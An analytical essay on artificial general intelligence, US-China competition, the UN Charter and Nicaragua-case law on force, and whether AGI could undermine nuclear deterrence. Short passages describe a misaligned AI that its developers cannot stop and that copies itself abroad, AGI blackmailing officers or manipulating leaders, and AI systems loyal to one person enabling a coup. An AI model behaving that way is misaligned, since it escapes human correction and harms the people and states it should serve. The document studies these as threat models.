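# Artificial General Intelligence, International Security and the Law on the Use of Force

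## What AGI means here, and what the UN Charter says about force

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of job, such as playing chess or identifying tanks in satellite photographs. An AGI could do most of the intellectual work that people do, including programming and military planning, and a state that had one might gain a large advantage over its rivals. International relations scholars and international lawyers have therefore begun to ask whether the prospect of AGI makes war between major powers more likely, and which responses by a worried state would be lawful.

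The law on the use of force starts from the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation. In it, member states promised not to use force against one another but kept a right to defend themselves. Judges have applied those rules to real conflicts, though not yet to one over AI. The strategic debate has a much weaker basis, because nobody knows when AGI will arrive and its definition is still disputed.

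### Where to set the bar

Writers on AGI agree on the general idea but not on how capable a system must be. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the term for systems that reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) has a stricter definition, under which AGI does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work.

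A system can meet some of these definitions of AGI but not others. One that drafts contracts as well as an ordinary solicitor, and does most other office work to the same standard, would meet the CNAS definition and probably that of Negele and colleagues, but not that of Rendall and colleagues. Negele and colleagues concede that researchers contest the term and use it inconsistently, and that some refuse to use it.

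AI models' uneven abilities make the threshold for AGI harder to set. Negele and colleagues describe a "jagged frontier": the models of 2025 reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet one of them could not reliably run a small vending machine business. Models have improved a great deal since then. But there is no obvious point at which a mix of successes and failures amounts to general intelligence, and people who weigh them differently will date AGI's arrival to different years. Rendall and colleagues note that a few writers maintain it has already arrived.

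Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. Much of the alarm in the strategic literature concerns superintelligence more than AGI. AGI could lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress once AI systems do AI research themselves.

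In the Aspen Strategy Group's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, written in about 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explains how AGI could lead to superintelligence. Suppose a company trains a system that is as good at AI research as its few best researchers. Training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which the company can then use to run many copies of the system at once, giving it the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated researchers. These design a system that is better at AI research, which designs a better one still, and so on. Bengio reports that some experts expect the move from AGI to superintelligence to take between a few months and a few years. Rendall and colleagues add that the loop could include hardware as well as software if AI also improves chip design and mass production.

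The start of the loop is already visible: AI coding agents do much of the engineering at AI companies. It is uncertain whether each round would yield enough improvement to drive the next. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who argue that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything outside the laboratory. That objection applies more to tanks and missile defences than to software, which engineers can copy in minutes.

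The lack of an agreed definition of AGI creates a practical problem for states. Other countries can detect a nuclear test with seismographs, but they would have no comparable way to detect AGI, and CNAS warns that its emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable". Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that existing tests of what models can do are imprecise and often off target. Two governments could therefore look at the same system and disagree, with one concluding that its rival had built AGI and the other sincerely denying it. A threat or treaty that depended on the word "AGI" would face the same problem unless it specified a measurement.

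### Who is building it, and how close they are

Companies train the most capable AI models at any time, known as frontier models, in large data centres, which are buildings full of chips that need a lot of power and cooling. They also run the models there for customers. Bengio described frontier development as "fully in private hands", and private firms still do most of it. This sets AI apart from nuclear weapons programmes, to which people often compare it. If one government wants to stop AI development in another country, the site is likely to be a commercial building with civilian staff, and its owner may not take orders from the state where it stands. There has been pressure for more government involvement. Rendall and colleagues recall that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to the US Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan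 Project to acquire AGI.

As of December 2026, the United States leads in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models, and China is the only other country near the frontier. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. With so many developers in China, it is hard to end the contest by holding back any single Chinese firm.

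Estimates of the AI gap between the United States and China depend on the measure used. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A few weeks earlier, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because when models improve quickly, a few points on a test can correspond to many months of work. The percentage doesn't show how long it would take to close the gap.

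The number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones is a poor guide to what would happen if either side changed course. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and similar routes. If American firms slowed down, the American-derived part would slow too, but nobody knows by how much.

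It is also doubtful that the United States and China are racing for the same thing. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they do not think that China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and says it might never become one. When the two countries' leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed AI and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

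Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved sharply. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts put a 50% chance on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. At the end of 2025, Negele and colleagues thought AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a much shorter estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would satisfy every definition of AGI above. As recently as August, the group member with the earliest forecast gave the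 superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up comes from AI itself. They take this to mean that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of reaching that pace by November below 4%, so they reworked the forecast using several methods. The simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and one version of the full model put it as early as February 2027.

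The revision depends heavily on one estimate about one company. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and a figure of 1.3 would remove much of the reason for the revision. Lifland and colleagues wrote in a hurry and admit that their modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion. Still, a government planning for the next few years could not reasonably treat AGI as a problem for the 2040s.

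### The ban on force and its exceptions

The *jus ad bellum* is the law on when a state may resort to force. Its central rule, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, bans "the threat or use of force" by members in their international relations. The ban protects the territory and political independence of "any state", and it also covers force that conflicts with the UN's purposes in some other way. This wording is broad enough to cover fighting that nobody would call a war and to protect states outside the organisation. But the rule governs relations between states, so what a government does with its own laboratories at home does not fall under it merely because neighbouring states are afraid.

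The leading judgment on these rules came in 1986 from the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and was also responsible for laying mines in Nicaraguan waters and for attacks on ports and oil installations. The Court rejected the United States' argument that it was helping to defend Nicaragua's neighbours, above all El Salvador, where rebels had received weapons through Nicaragua.

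For procedural reasons the Court could not apply the Charter directly, so it relied on customary international law, the unwritten law that arises when states generally follow a practice and accept it as binding. It found the same basic ban on force there. States often break the ban, but the Court held that a customary rule does not require perfect compliance. When a state justifies its use of force by invoking a recognised exception, it confirms the rule, whether or not the justification is valid.

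The Charter has two main exceptions to its ban on force. The first is action by the Security Council, a body of fifteen states with primary responsibility for peace. The Council may determine that a threat to the peace exists, order measures such as interrupting trade or communications, and take military action if it considers those measures inadequate. UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. A decision of this kind requires nine votes, including those of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), so each of the two leading AI powers can veto action against itself.

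The other exception is self-defence. Under Article 51 a state keeps its "inherent right" to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace. It must report its actions to the Council immediately. Other states may come to its aid, which lawyers call collective self-defence. In the Nicaragua case the Court held that the victim must first declare itself that it has suffered an armed attack, and must ask for help.

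Consent works differently because it means there is no breach. If a government invites foreign troops onto its territory, their presence is not a use of force against it. The Court accepted that a government can make such a request but held that an opposition group cannot, because otherwise any state could enter another whenever a faction there was willing to invite it. By the same reasoning, a government could invite an ally to help it shut down a dangerous data centre on its own territory.

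The rules on when a state may use force, the *jus ad bellum*, are separate from the rules on how parties must fight once fighting has begun, called international humanitarian law or *jus in bello*. For example, an autonomous weapon's ability to tell a soldier from a civilian matters under humanitarian law, while the *jus ad bellum* determines whether the state could lawfully send the weapon across the border at all. A state can comply with one body of law and breach the other. The United States breached both off Nicaragua, because laying mines there was an unlawful use of force and failing to warn shipping about them violated humanitarian principles.

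### From a use of force to an armed attack

Article 2(4) prohibits the use of "force", but Article 51 allows self-defence only against an "armed attack", and the Charter defines neither term. In the Nicaragua case, the Court treated this difference as deliberate and distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force", which amount to armed attacks, from less grave ones. Some uses of force are therefore illegal but do not give any state a right to respond with force in self-defence.

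If a state's soldiers fire across a disputed frontier at a patrol, wound two men and withdraw, the state has very probably broken Article 2(4). If it sends three divisions over the border to seize a province, it has broken Article 2(4) and also carried out an armed attack, so its neighbour may go to war in response. The International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks from lesser uses of force by their "scale and effects", and gave "a mere frontier incident" as its example of a lesser use. The Court set out this test when it considered irregular fighters. It held that sending armed bands into another country counts as an armed attack if the operation would have counted as one had regular troops carried it out.

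The judgment supports a rough ranking of rules, which also includes the ban on intervention. Under this ban, a state may not coerce another over matters the other is free to decide, such as its political system or foreign policy.

| Conduct | How the Court classed it |
|---|---|
| Stopping aid, cutting a sugar import quota by 90 per cent, a trade embargo | No breach of the ban on intervention |
| Giving rebels money | Unlawful intervention, but in itself no use of force |
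| Arming and training rebels | Threat or use of force, but no armed attack |
| Mining ports, attacking oil installations and a naval base | Use of force |
| Sending armed bands whose operations equal a regular army's attack in scale and effects | Armed attack |

The Court gave no figure for scale and no list of effects, so borderline cases remained difficult to decide. Nicaragua had made incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica, and the Court said it knew too little about them to decide whether they amounted, "singly or collectively", to an armed attack. The phrase leaves open the possibility that several smaller uses of force might together amount to an armed attack.

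The Court also left open part of what the victim of a lesser use of force may do. It said clearly that other states may not use force to help the victim. It said the victim itself may take "proportionate counter-measures", meaning normally unlawful acts that a state may take in response to a wrong, but declined to rule on whether these could ever include force. The gap is sensibly meant to keep a skirmish from justifying a war, but it also means that a state could suffer real and illegal damage to a laboratory, for example, and have no clear right to respond with force. None of this applies unless the conduct counts as a state's under the separate rules on attribution.

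### Necessity and proportionality

An armed attack gives rise to a right of self-defence, but the response must be necessary, meaning that the state has no adequate alternative to force, and proportionate, meaning that it uses no more force than the defence requires. Article 51 does not mention either condition. The Court treated both as well-established customary law, and both parties in the Nicaragua case accepted them.

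The Court found the American operations against Nicaragua neither necessary nor proportionate. El Salvador's government had completely repulsed a major rebel offensive by January 1981, months before the American measures began. El Salvador had thus survived the main danger without them, so the Court could not regard them as necessary. The exact amount of help that El Salvador's rebels had received from Nicaragua was uncertain, but on any estimate the mining of harbours and the attacks on oil installations were out of proportion to it. The Court added that the United States had continued its operations long after any supposed attack could reasonably have been contemplated.

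These findings were not strictly needed, because the Court had already decided that no armed attack had taken place. Even proportionate force is unlawful if there was no attack to defend against. The Court's phrase "proportional to the armed attack" also leaves some doubt about how to measure proportionality. It suggests comparing the amount of force each side used, but lawyers more often ask how much force is needed to end the attack, which can be more or less than the attacker used.

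### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

Strategists distinguish pre-emptive attacks from preventive ones by how close the enemy is to striking. An attack is pre-emptive if the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike, as in the bombing of aircraft while their crews load them for a raid. It is preventive if no enemy strike is under way or about to begin and the attacker wants to stop a danger that may arise later, as in the bombing of a factory that will build such aircraft in three years. On these definitions, a raid on a data centre to keep a rival from finishing an AGI would nearly always be preventive, however close the project was to completion, because a finished AGI is not itself an attack. The raid would be pre-emptive only if the attacker believed the rival was about to strike.

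Lawyers use the words less consistently. The Charter never uses "pre-emptive", and it uses "preventive" only for lawful action by the United Nations or its Security Council. Legal writers tend to organise the subject around imminence, meaning how close an attack must be before a state may act first, if the law allows that at all. Many of them call a response to an imminent attack "anticipatory" self-defence, and some keep "pre-emptive" for strikes against more distant threats, which a strategist would call preventive. A lawyer who condemns pre-emption and a general who defends it may therefore have different acts in mind. Lawyers have long disputed whether the law permits any of these acts. The Nicaragua judgment does not resolve the dispute, because neither party had raised the question of an imminent attack and the Court therefore expressed no view on it.

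## How AGI could shift power between states, and whether it could undo nuclear deterrence

How much a government should fear a rival's AGI depends on what the rival could do with it. The most alarming possibility is that AGI, or the superintelligence that might follow it, would bring a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage". CNAS is more doubtful because a state that builds AGI must still turn it into wealth, power and influence, which CNAS thinks could sometimes prove unworkable.

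CNAS proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control, and downstream political effects. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has a partly overlapping list of five dangers. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI could suddenly produce "wonder weapons", shift the global balance of power, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, give rise to artificial agents that threaten security themselves, and make relations between states less stable. CNAS concentrates on how one state could gain on another, whereas several of RAND's dangers could leave every state worse off.

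No state has yet gained power from AGI by any of these routes, and CNAS calls its own method "informed speculation". Still, each route depends on steps that can be examined, and some of them are familiar from older technologies.

### Economic growth

A 2026 OpenAI paper on international security argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. One of its examples is the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough for sailors to calculate their longitude. Its makers built it for commercial shipping, but it also allowed European navies to reach states that had been safe from them. OpenAI has an interest in this reading of history because it sells general-purpose AI, but the chronometer is a fair example.

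For AGI to do something similar, the systems would have to do work that people will pay for, more cheaply than the alternatives. Firms and ministries would have to reorganise around them. Production would have to rise even where energy, materials or building permits are short, and the government would have to direct some of the new wealth towards its own ends. A country could fail at any of these steps. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* lists economic and military decline from slow adoption of AI among the dangers to states, but also warns that excessive adoption could gradually displace people from decision-making.

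If the first state to develop AGI is slow to put it to use, rivals can catch up. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Karl Mueller assumes that major economies and militaries would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. He suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first and then making better use of it. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China wins, which would make little sense if a lead were sure to last.

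Aschenbrenner and those who share his view reply that if an intelligence explosion followed AGI, the leader's systems would improve while the follower was still copying an older version, and a gap of a few months could grow into one that nobody could close. The economic argument therefore depends largely on whether a lead grows or disappears as others copy it. Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of American ones, but this doesn't show whether they could keep up during an intelligence explosion.

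James Fearon, a political scientist who also wrote for the RAND collection, doubts that a lack of intelligence is what holds societies back. AI solves well-defined problems such as protein folding, and a solution can lead quickly to a new drug. Fearon expects much slower progress where a good result requires many people to change what they do, because they want different things and don't share everything they know. He cites Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual preferences into a collective choice can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem seems weak support for his point, since factories and armies work without an ideal voting rule. His practical observation that any large reorganisation involves thousands of small decisions and quarrels is more convincing.

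### Control of information

A state could also gain power by influencing what people elsewhere read and believe. Many people abroad would have to rely on AI systems that the state controls, or read material that its systems produce. They would also have to trust what they read, and their beliefs would have to change what their governments do. CNAS is concerned enough to recommend that the United States limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy.

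Some AGI enthusiasts expect much more. Mueller reports a claim that AGI could provide tools to "manipulate and reprogram adversary political systems", which would let a state defeat a rival without fighting. Fearon calls the idea of quickly persuading huge majorities of anything one likes "fanciful", and notes that social media has so far split people into groups with incompatible accounts of the facts and made them more sceptical that anyone can be trusted. More persuasive software would probably add to this division and distrust, but distrust also makes it harder for a propagandist to convince people of anything in particular. An information campaign could therefore weaken a rival country without giving the attacker much control over it, though weakening the rival would be enough for some governments.

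### Military capability

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe what a country might attempt if it alone had AGI. It could develop hypersonic missiles or genetically targeted bioweapons with the equivalent of a nation of geniuses, fly millions of combat drones with the skill of a fighter ace, and attack an enemy's computer defences with "100 million Alan Turings". Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, find it easy to imagine such a country beating all the others in a conventional war.

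States would still have to procure and produce new hardware, and their armies would have to learn to fight with it. Fearon therefore suspects that the largest military gains will go to the states that use AGI to make their arms industries far more efficient, and that doing so depends more on government and society than on the AI.

Adopting a new weapon early helps. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow the Russian advance. If AGI made Chinese missile attacks faster and more accurate, they could disable American forces early in an assault on Taiwan. Once several countries have the technology, however, Fearon guesses that it will favour the defender. An army that wants to take territory has to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting make it easier to hit.

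Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of the profession. Such a workforce could upset the balance between attack and defence in computer networks almost at once, because software does not require new factories. Fearon thinks that if both sides had it, it might even discourage war, because no general could be sure that the enemy had not penetrated the systems an operation relied on. A one-sided advantage would be far more dangerous. A state that could clear every intruder from its own networks while disabling the other side's command and targeting systems would greatly strengthen its ordinary forces, at least for a while, though Fearon does not know whether this is realistic.

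### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

There is now a real example of the computer-security route, although it does not involve AGI. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so anyone capable of finding them could have done so earlier.

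A smaller precedent came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use, but the later discoveries concern cryptography that is in use. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reported that three US cybersecurity bodies acknowledged these discoveries on 2 December, saying that they posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the National Security Agency urged those who run the most sensitive government networks, including secret and military ones, to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum encryption, which rests on different mathematics.

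Two private companies had found something an intelligence service would obviously value, and they decided what to do with it. They told the US government promptly, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and are withholding their methods. The early notice gave the government a head start in protecting its own networks and, in principle, in reading other people's, though there is no public evidence that it has tried to do so. OpenAI had already faced a similar decision in September. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and at first limited the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers.

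To gain power from a discovery like this, a state would still have to turn the mathematics into a working attack and use it on important systems before their owners replace the encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Two laboratories made such discoveries independently within months of each other, so a third probably can too, and the companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones. A state may therefore gain a real advantage but hold it only briefly.

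### Loss of control and political effects

AGI could also reduce its owner's power. A state that handed important work to a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might be unable to correct or stop it. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition makes this more likely because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. He thinks this is already happening in the commercial sector.

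Whether a loss of control would shift power between states depends on how far the damage spread. If a runaway system crippled only the networks of the country that built it, that country's rivals would gain. If it copied itself abroad, everybody would lose, and the disaster would fit RAND's category of artificial agents that themselves threaten security. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* summarizes a talk in which Mitre warned that progress on one of the five problems can worsen another. For example, a government that hurries to get the wonder weapons first has less time to check that it can control them.

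Political effects are the hardest to trace. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's impact on society, at home and abroad, to preserve social cohesion. A country could become richer and still lose influence if the gains went to a few people and the rest turned against its institutions or alliances. AGI could also change who holds power within a country. Fearon cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on AI-enabled coups, in which a head of state, a general or the leader of an AI project builds a workforce of AI systems loyal to one person. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse, and loyal AI systems would remove that check. Fearon concludes that if AGI brought godlike powers, it would make little sense to race for them, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

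### What nuclear weapons prevent

Economic growth, propaganda and better drones could make a state much stronger, but none of them would let it dominate a rival that could still destroy its cities. The strongest argument that AGI could give a state a decisive advantage is therefore that it could take away a rival's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike.

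Fearon draws on the economist Thomas Schelling to explain why this capability matters so much. Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict the greatest harm on the enemy's people. A state with nuclear missiles can do so even if it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. In an earlier age it would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion.

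Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which states bid by accepting a risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the prize, so extra tanks or a larger economy do not decide the outcome. If AGI left nuclear arsenals in place, it would make a state better at fighting conventional wars, but confrontations with other nuclear powers would still depend on how much nuclear risk each side would accept.

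Goldstein and Salib accept much of this. They argue that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, and that the world will become very dangerous, whoever wins, if AGI disrupts it. Aschenbrenner makes the best-known argument that AGI would disrupt deterrence. As Goldstein and Salib summarise it, superintelligent AI would use sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether he is right, and Fearon thinks he is very probably wrong. Fearon also lists a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang among the many works that compare AGI's likely effects to those of the nuclear revolution.

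Part of the disagreement is about what one may assume AGI could do. Fearon complains of "AGI Calvinball", after the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. Whenever a critic names an obstacle, someone can reply that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find a way round it. Fearon prefers to ask what no intelligence could do, such as travel faster than light or predict a coin toss without detailed information about the toss. He uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence, so he means his argument to cover the superintelligence Aschenbrenner describes too.

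### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

To disarm a large nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, lorry-mounted missiles, bombers and buried stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. Any submarine the attacker missed could fire back.

Better analysis can extract more information from faint signals, but only if those signals reach a sensor. Goldstein and Salib note that physics limits how much usable information, such as engine noise, travels through churning seawater. On land, a commander can decide by coin toss where to send a mobile launcher, so that studying the commander's habits won't predict the choice. However, a satellite may still see the launcher once it is on the road.

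The defence analyst Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon relies on, argues that a defender can make the search for its launchers as hard as it likes by adding decoys and other forms of deception. He also says that sensor fusion, which means combining many streams of data into one picture, may be beyond any possible computer at this scale. Results about what computers cannot solve should carry limited weight on their own, since programs often find good approximate answers to problems that nobody can solve exactly. But an approximate answer may not be good enough for a disarming strike, which fails if it misses a few weapons.

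Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy anti-submarine forces could not follow. A lake is much easier to search than an ocean, so the move would trade concealment for protection, and it is hard to know how well it would work against swarms of small drones.

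Another difficulty, which may be the most serious, is that the attacker cannot rehearse destroying another country's actual arsenal. Engineers, by contrast, can improve an air traffic control system because it runs every day and they see its mistakes. The attacker would instead have to rely on simulations based on guesses about equipment and people that the enemy takes care to hide. An AGI might produce better simulations, but its owners would struggle to tell whether they were better or badly misleading, and they would be risking their own cities by acting on them.

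### Disabling command systems

Another approach is to stop anyone from launching the weapons. A superintelligent hacker might break into the system that carries launch orders or damage the weapons through their software. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme in roughly this way.

The usual defence is an air gap, which means the system has no connection to outside networks. Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons are fairly primitive and that nobody can hack them directly, though launch orders have to travel through systems that an AI might attack. Stuxnet, however, crossed an air gap, probably on a memory stick that somebody carried inside. Fearon recommends much stricter separation than states practise now. He also points out that a state whose command system is disabled will repair it and still have its bombs, unless the attacker destroys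 them or overthrows the government first.

Some orders, such as those to submarines, have to go by radio. For these, Fearon would use strong encryption together with random tables of codes that sender and receiver hold on paper. He wrote this in 2025, before the cryptographic discoveries, which make encryption less reassuring. Nobody has named the algorithms in question or suggested that nuclear command systems use them, but AI did find a flaw in mathematics that experts had trusted, and a government can't rule out another. The paper codes avoid this weakness if the tables are truly random and never reused, because an eavesdropper, however intelligent, then has no pattern to work on.

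An AGI might also target people, by blackmailing officers or manipulating a country's leaders. Fearon admits he does not know what could be done about a machine that can do this on a large scale, and adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in that case.

### Why a missile defence would have to be nearly perfect

An attacker that could not destroy every weapon might hope to shoot down the rest. Suppose a state has 2,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 90% of them, which would be a remarkable success. The victim fires back with the remaining 200. If the attacker's defences stop 99% of those, two get through on average, which could destroy the centres of two large cities.

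The average also doesn't show how unlikely complete success is. If each interception succeeds or fails independently, the chance of stopping all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%. For a 90% chance of stopping them all, the defence would have to be about 99.95% reliable against each one.

| Surviving warheads | Share the defence stops | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
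|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 20 | Practically nil |
| 200 | 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Interceptors share software and sensors, so their failures may not be independent. A defence that worked perfectly 99% of the time and failed completely the other 1% would also let through two warheads on average, but with a 1% chance of letting through all 200. A government could tell this system from one with independent failures only by realistic testing, and it can't reproduce an enemy attack of 200 warheads.

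The victim can make its retaliation harder to stop. If it adds 800 convincing decoys to its 200 warheads, and the attacker has 500 interceptors that never miss but can't tell warheads from decoys, about half of the warheads will land. Fearon also mentions hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre unpredictably, and systems that send a warhead partway round the Earth in orbit before bringing it down. If the victim feared that an AGI might seize control of its missiles in flight, it could program them before launch and cut off all contact afterwards, though Fearon concedes that this would be dangerous.

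A state could deliver nuclear weapons in ways that avoid missile defences altogether. Russia, worried about American defences, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo. A desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance, perhaps along drug-smuggling routes. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields there, which shows that a state can get weapons far inside a hostile country. Fearon suggests it would be remarkable if an AGI could detect every such attempt.

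### Where deterrence is weaker

Fearon concludes that AGI "will not lead to repeal of the nuclear revolution", but his evidence supports a slightly narrower claim, that a state with a large, well-hidden arsenal and time to adapt it could keep its ability to retaliate.

Small arsenals are more exposed. As the table shows, a state with only 20 surviving warheads is much less likely to land one against the same defence, and it has fewer submarines and launchers to hide. North Korea is Fearon's main example of how nuclear weapons protect the weak, yet such a state would probably be the first to lose that protection. Partial success might also tempt an attacker. Cutting the expected retaliation from hundreds of warheads to two does not make a first strike safe, but leaders who believed they were about to lose everything might accept that much retaliation. Fearon thinks such a deliberate attack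 is unlikely and expects more danger from mutual fear in a crisis.

Most of the countermeasures, such as building decoys and rebuilding command networks, take years, but the attacker would also need time to manufacture its sensors, drones and interceptors. If both sides are limited by how fast they can build, the defender can probably keep up. An attack made entirely of software would be more dangerous, because it could arrive before the defender knew it needed a response.

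These countermeasures would preserve deterrence but make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely, so AGI could make nuclear weapons more dangerous without making them useless. Goldstein and Salib observe that, so far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch in the United States, and that fear of assassination by drone might lead the country to give more people that power. Other states might install a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically unless somebody keeps cancelling the order. A weak state could threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own soil and bring on a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent.

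Nuclear threats also work only when the stakes are high enough to make them believable. America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody expected Washington to risk its own cities over it. Goldstein and Salib infer that a country with AGI could win proxy wars and push rivals out of disputed regions such as the South China Sea while leaving their home territory alone. If the United States lost the race to AGI, it would lose much of its ability to police conflicts abroad but could still defend itself. The winner's advantage would not be decisive, but the countries being fought over would still be in danger.

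### Weapons of mass destruction in more hands

Fearon worries more about the third item on RAND's list, help for people who could not otherwise build weapons of mass destruction, than about any of this. If AGI let individuals everywhere design and release deadly, highly infectious germs, he considers it obvious that more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Laboratory accidents would also become more likely. He also thinks AGI might make radiological weapons, and perhaps nuclear ones, easier to obtain.

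Deterrence does little against small groups that might use germ weapons. A government considering such weapons has to think about retaliation and about its own population falling ill. A small group with no territory may have nothing that anyone can threaten, and some groups would not care about retaliation or illness.

However, besides knowing how to make a weapon, a would-be attacker has had to produce the agent in quantity and spread it, which is difficult and gives the police more chance to notice. A germ that passed easily from person to person would remove much of that obstacle because it would spread by itself. Fearon cites a 2025 review by Nicole Wheeler that found experts divided on whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen. AGI might also speed up vaccine development, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people, and an infection can spread in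 the meantime.

The United States and China have a reason to work together here, because neither gains if a third party can start a pandemic. Washington and Moscow once cooperated in a similar way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But Fearon expects biology to be much harder to control than uranium. Research that could produce a weapon also produces medicines, so governments will want to leave it widely open, and an inspector may not be able to tell which of the two a laboratory is working on.

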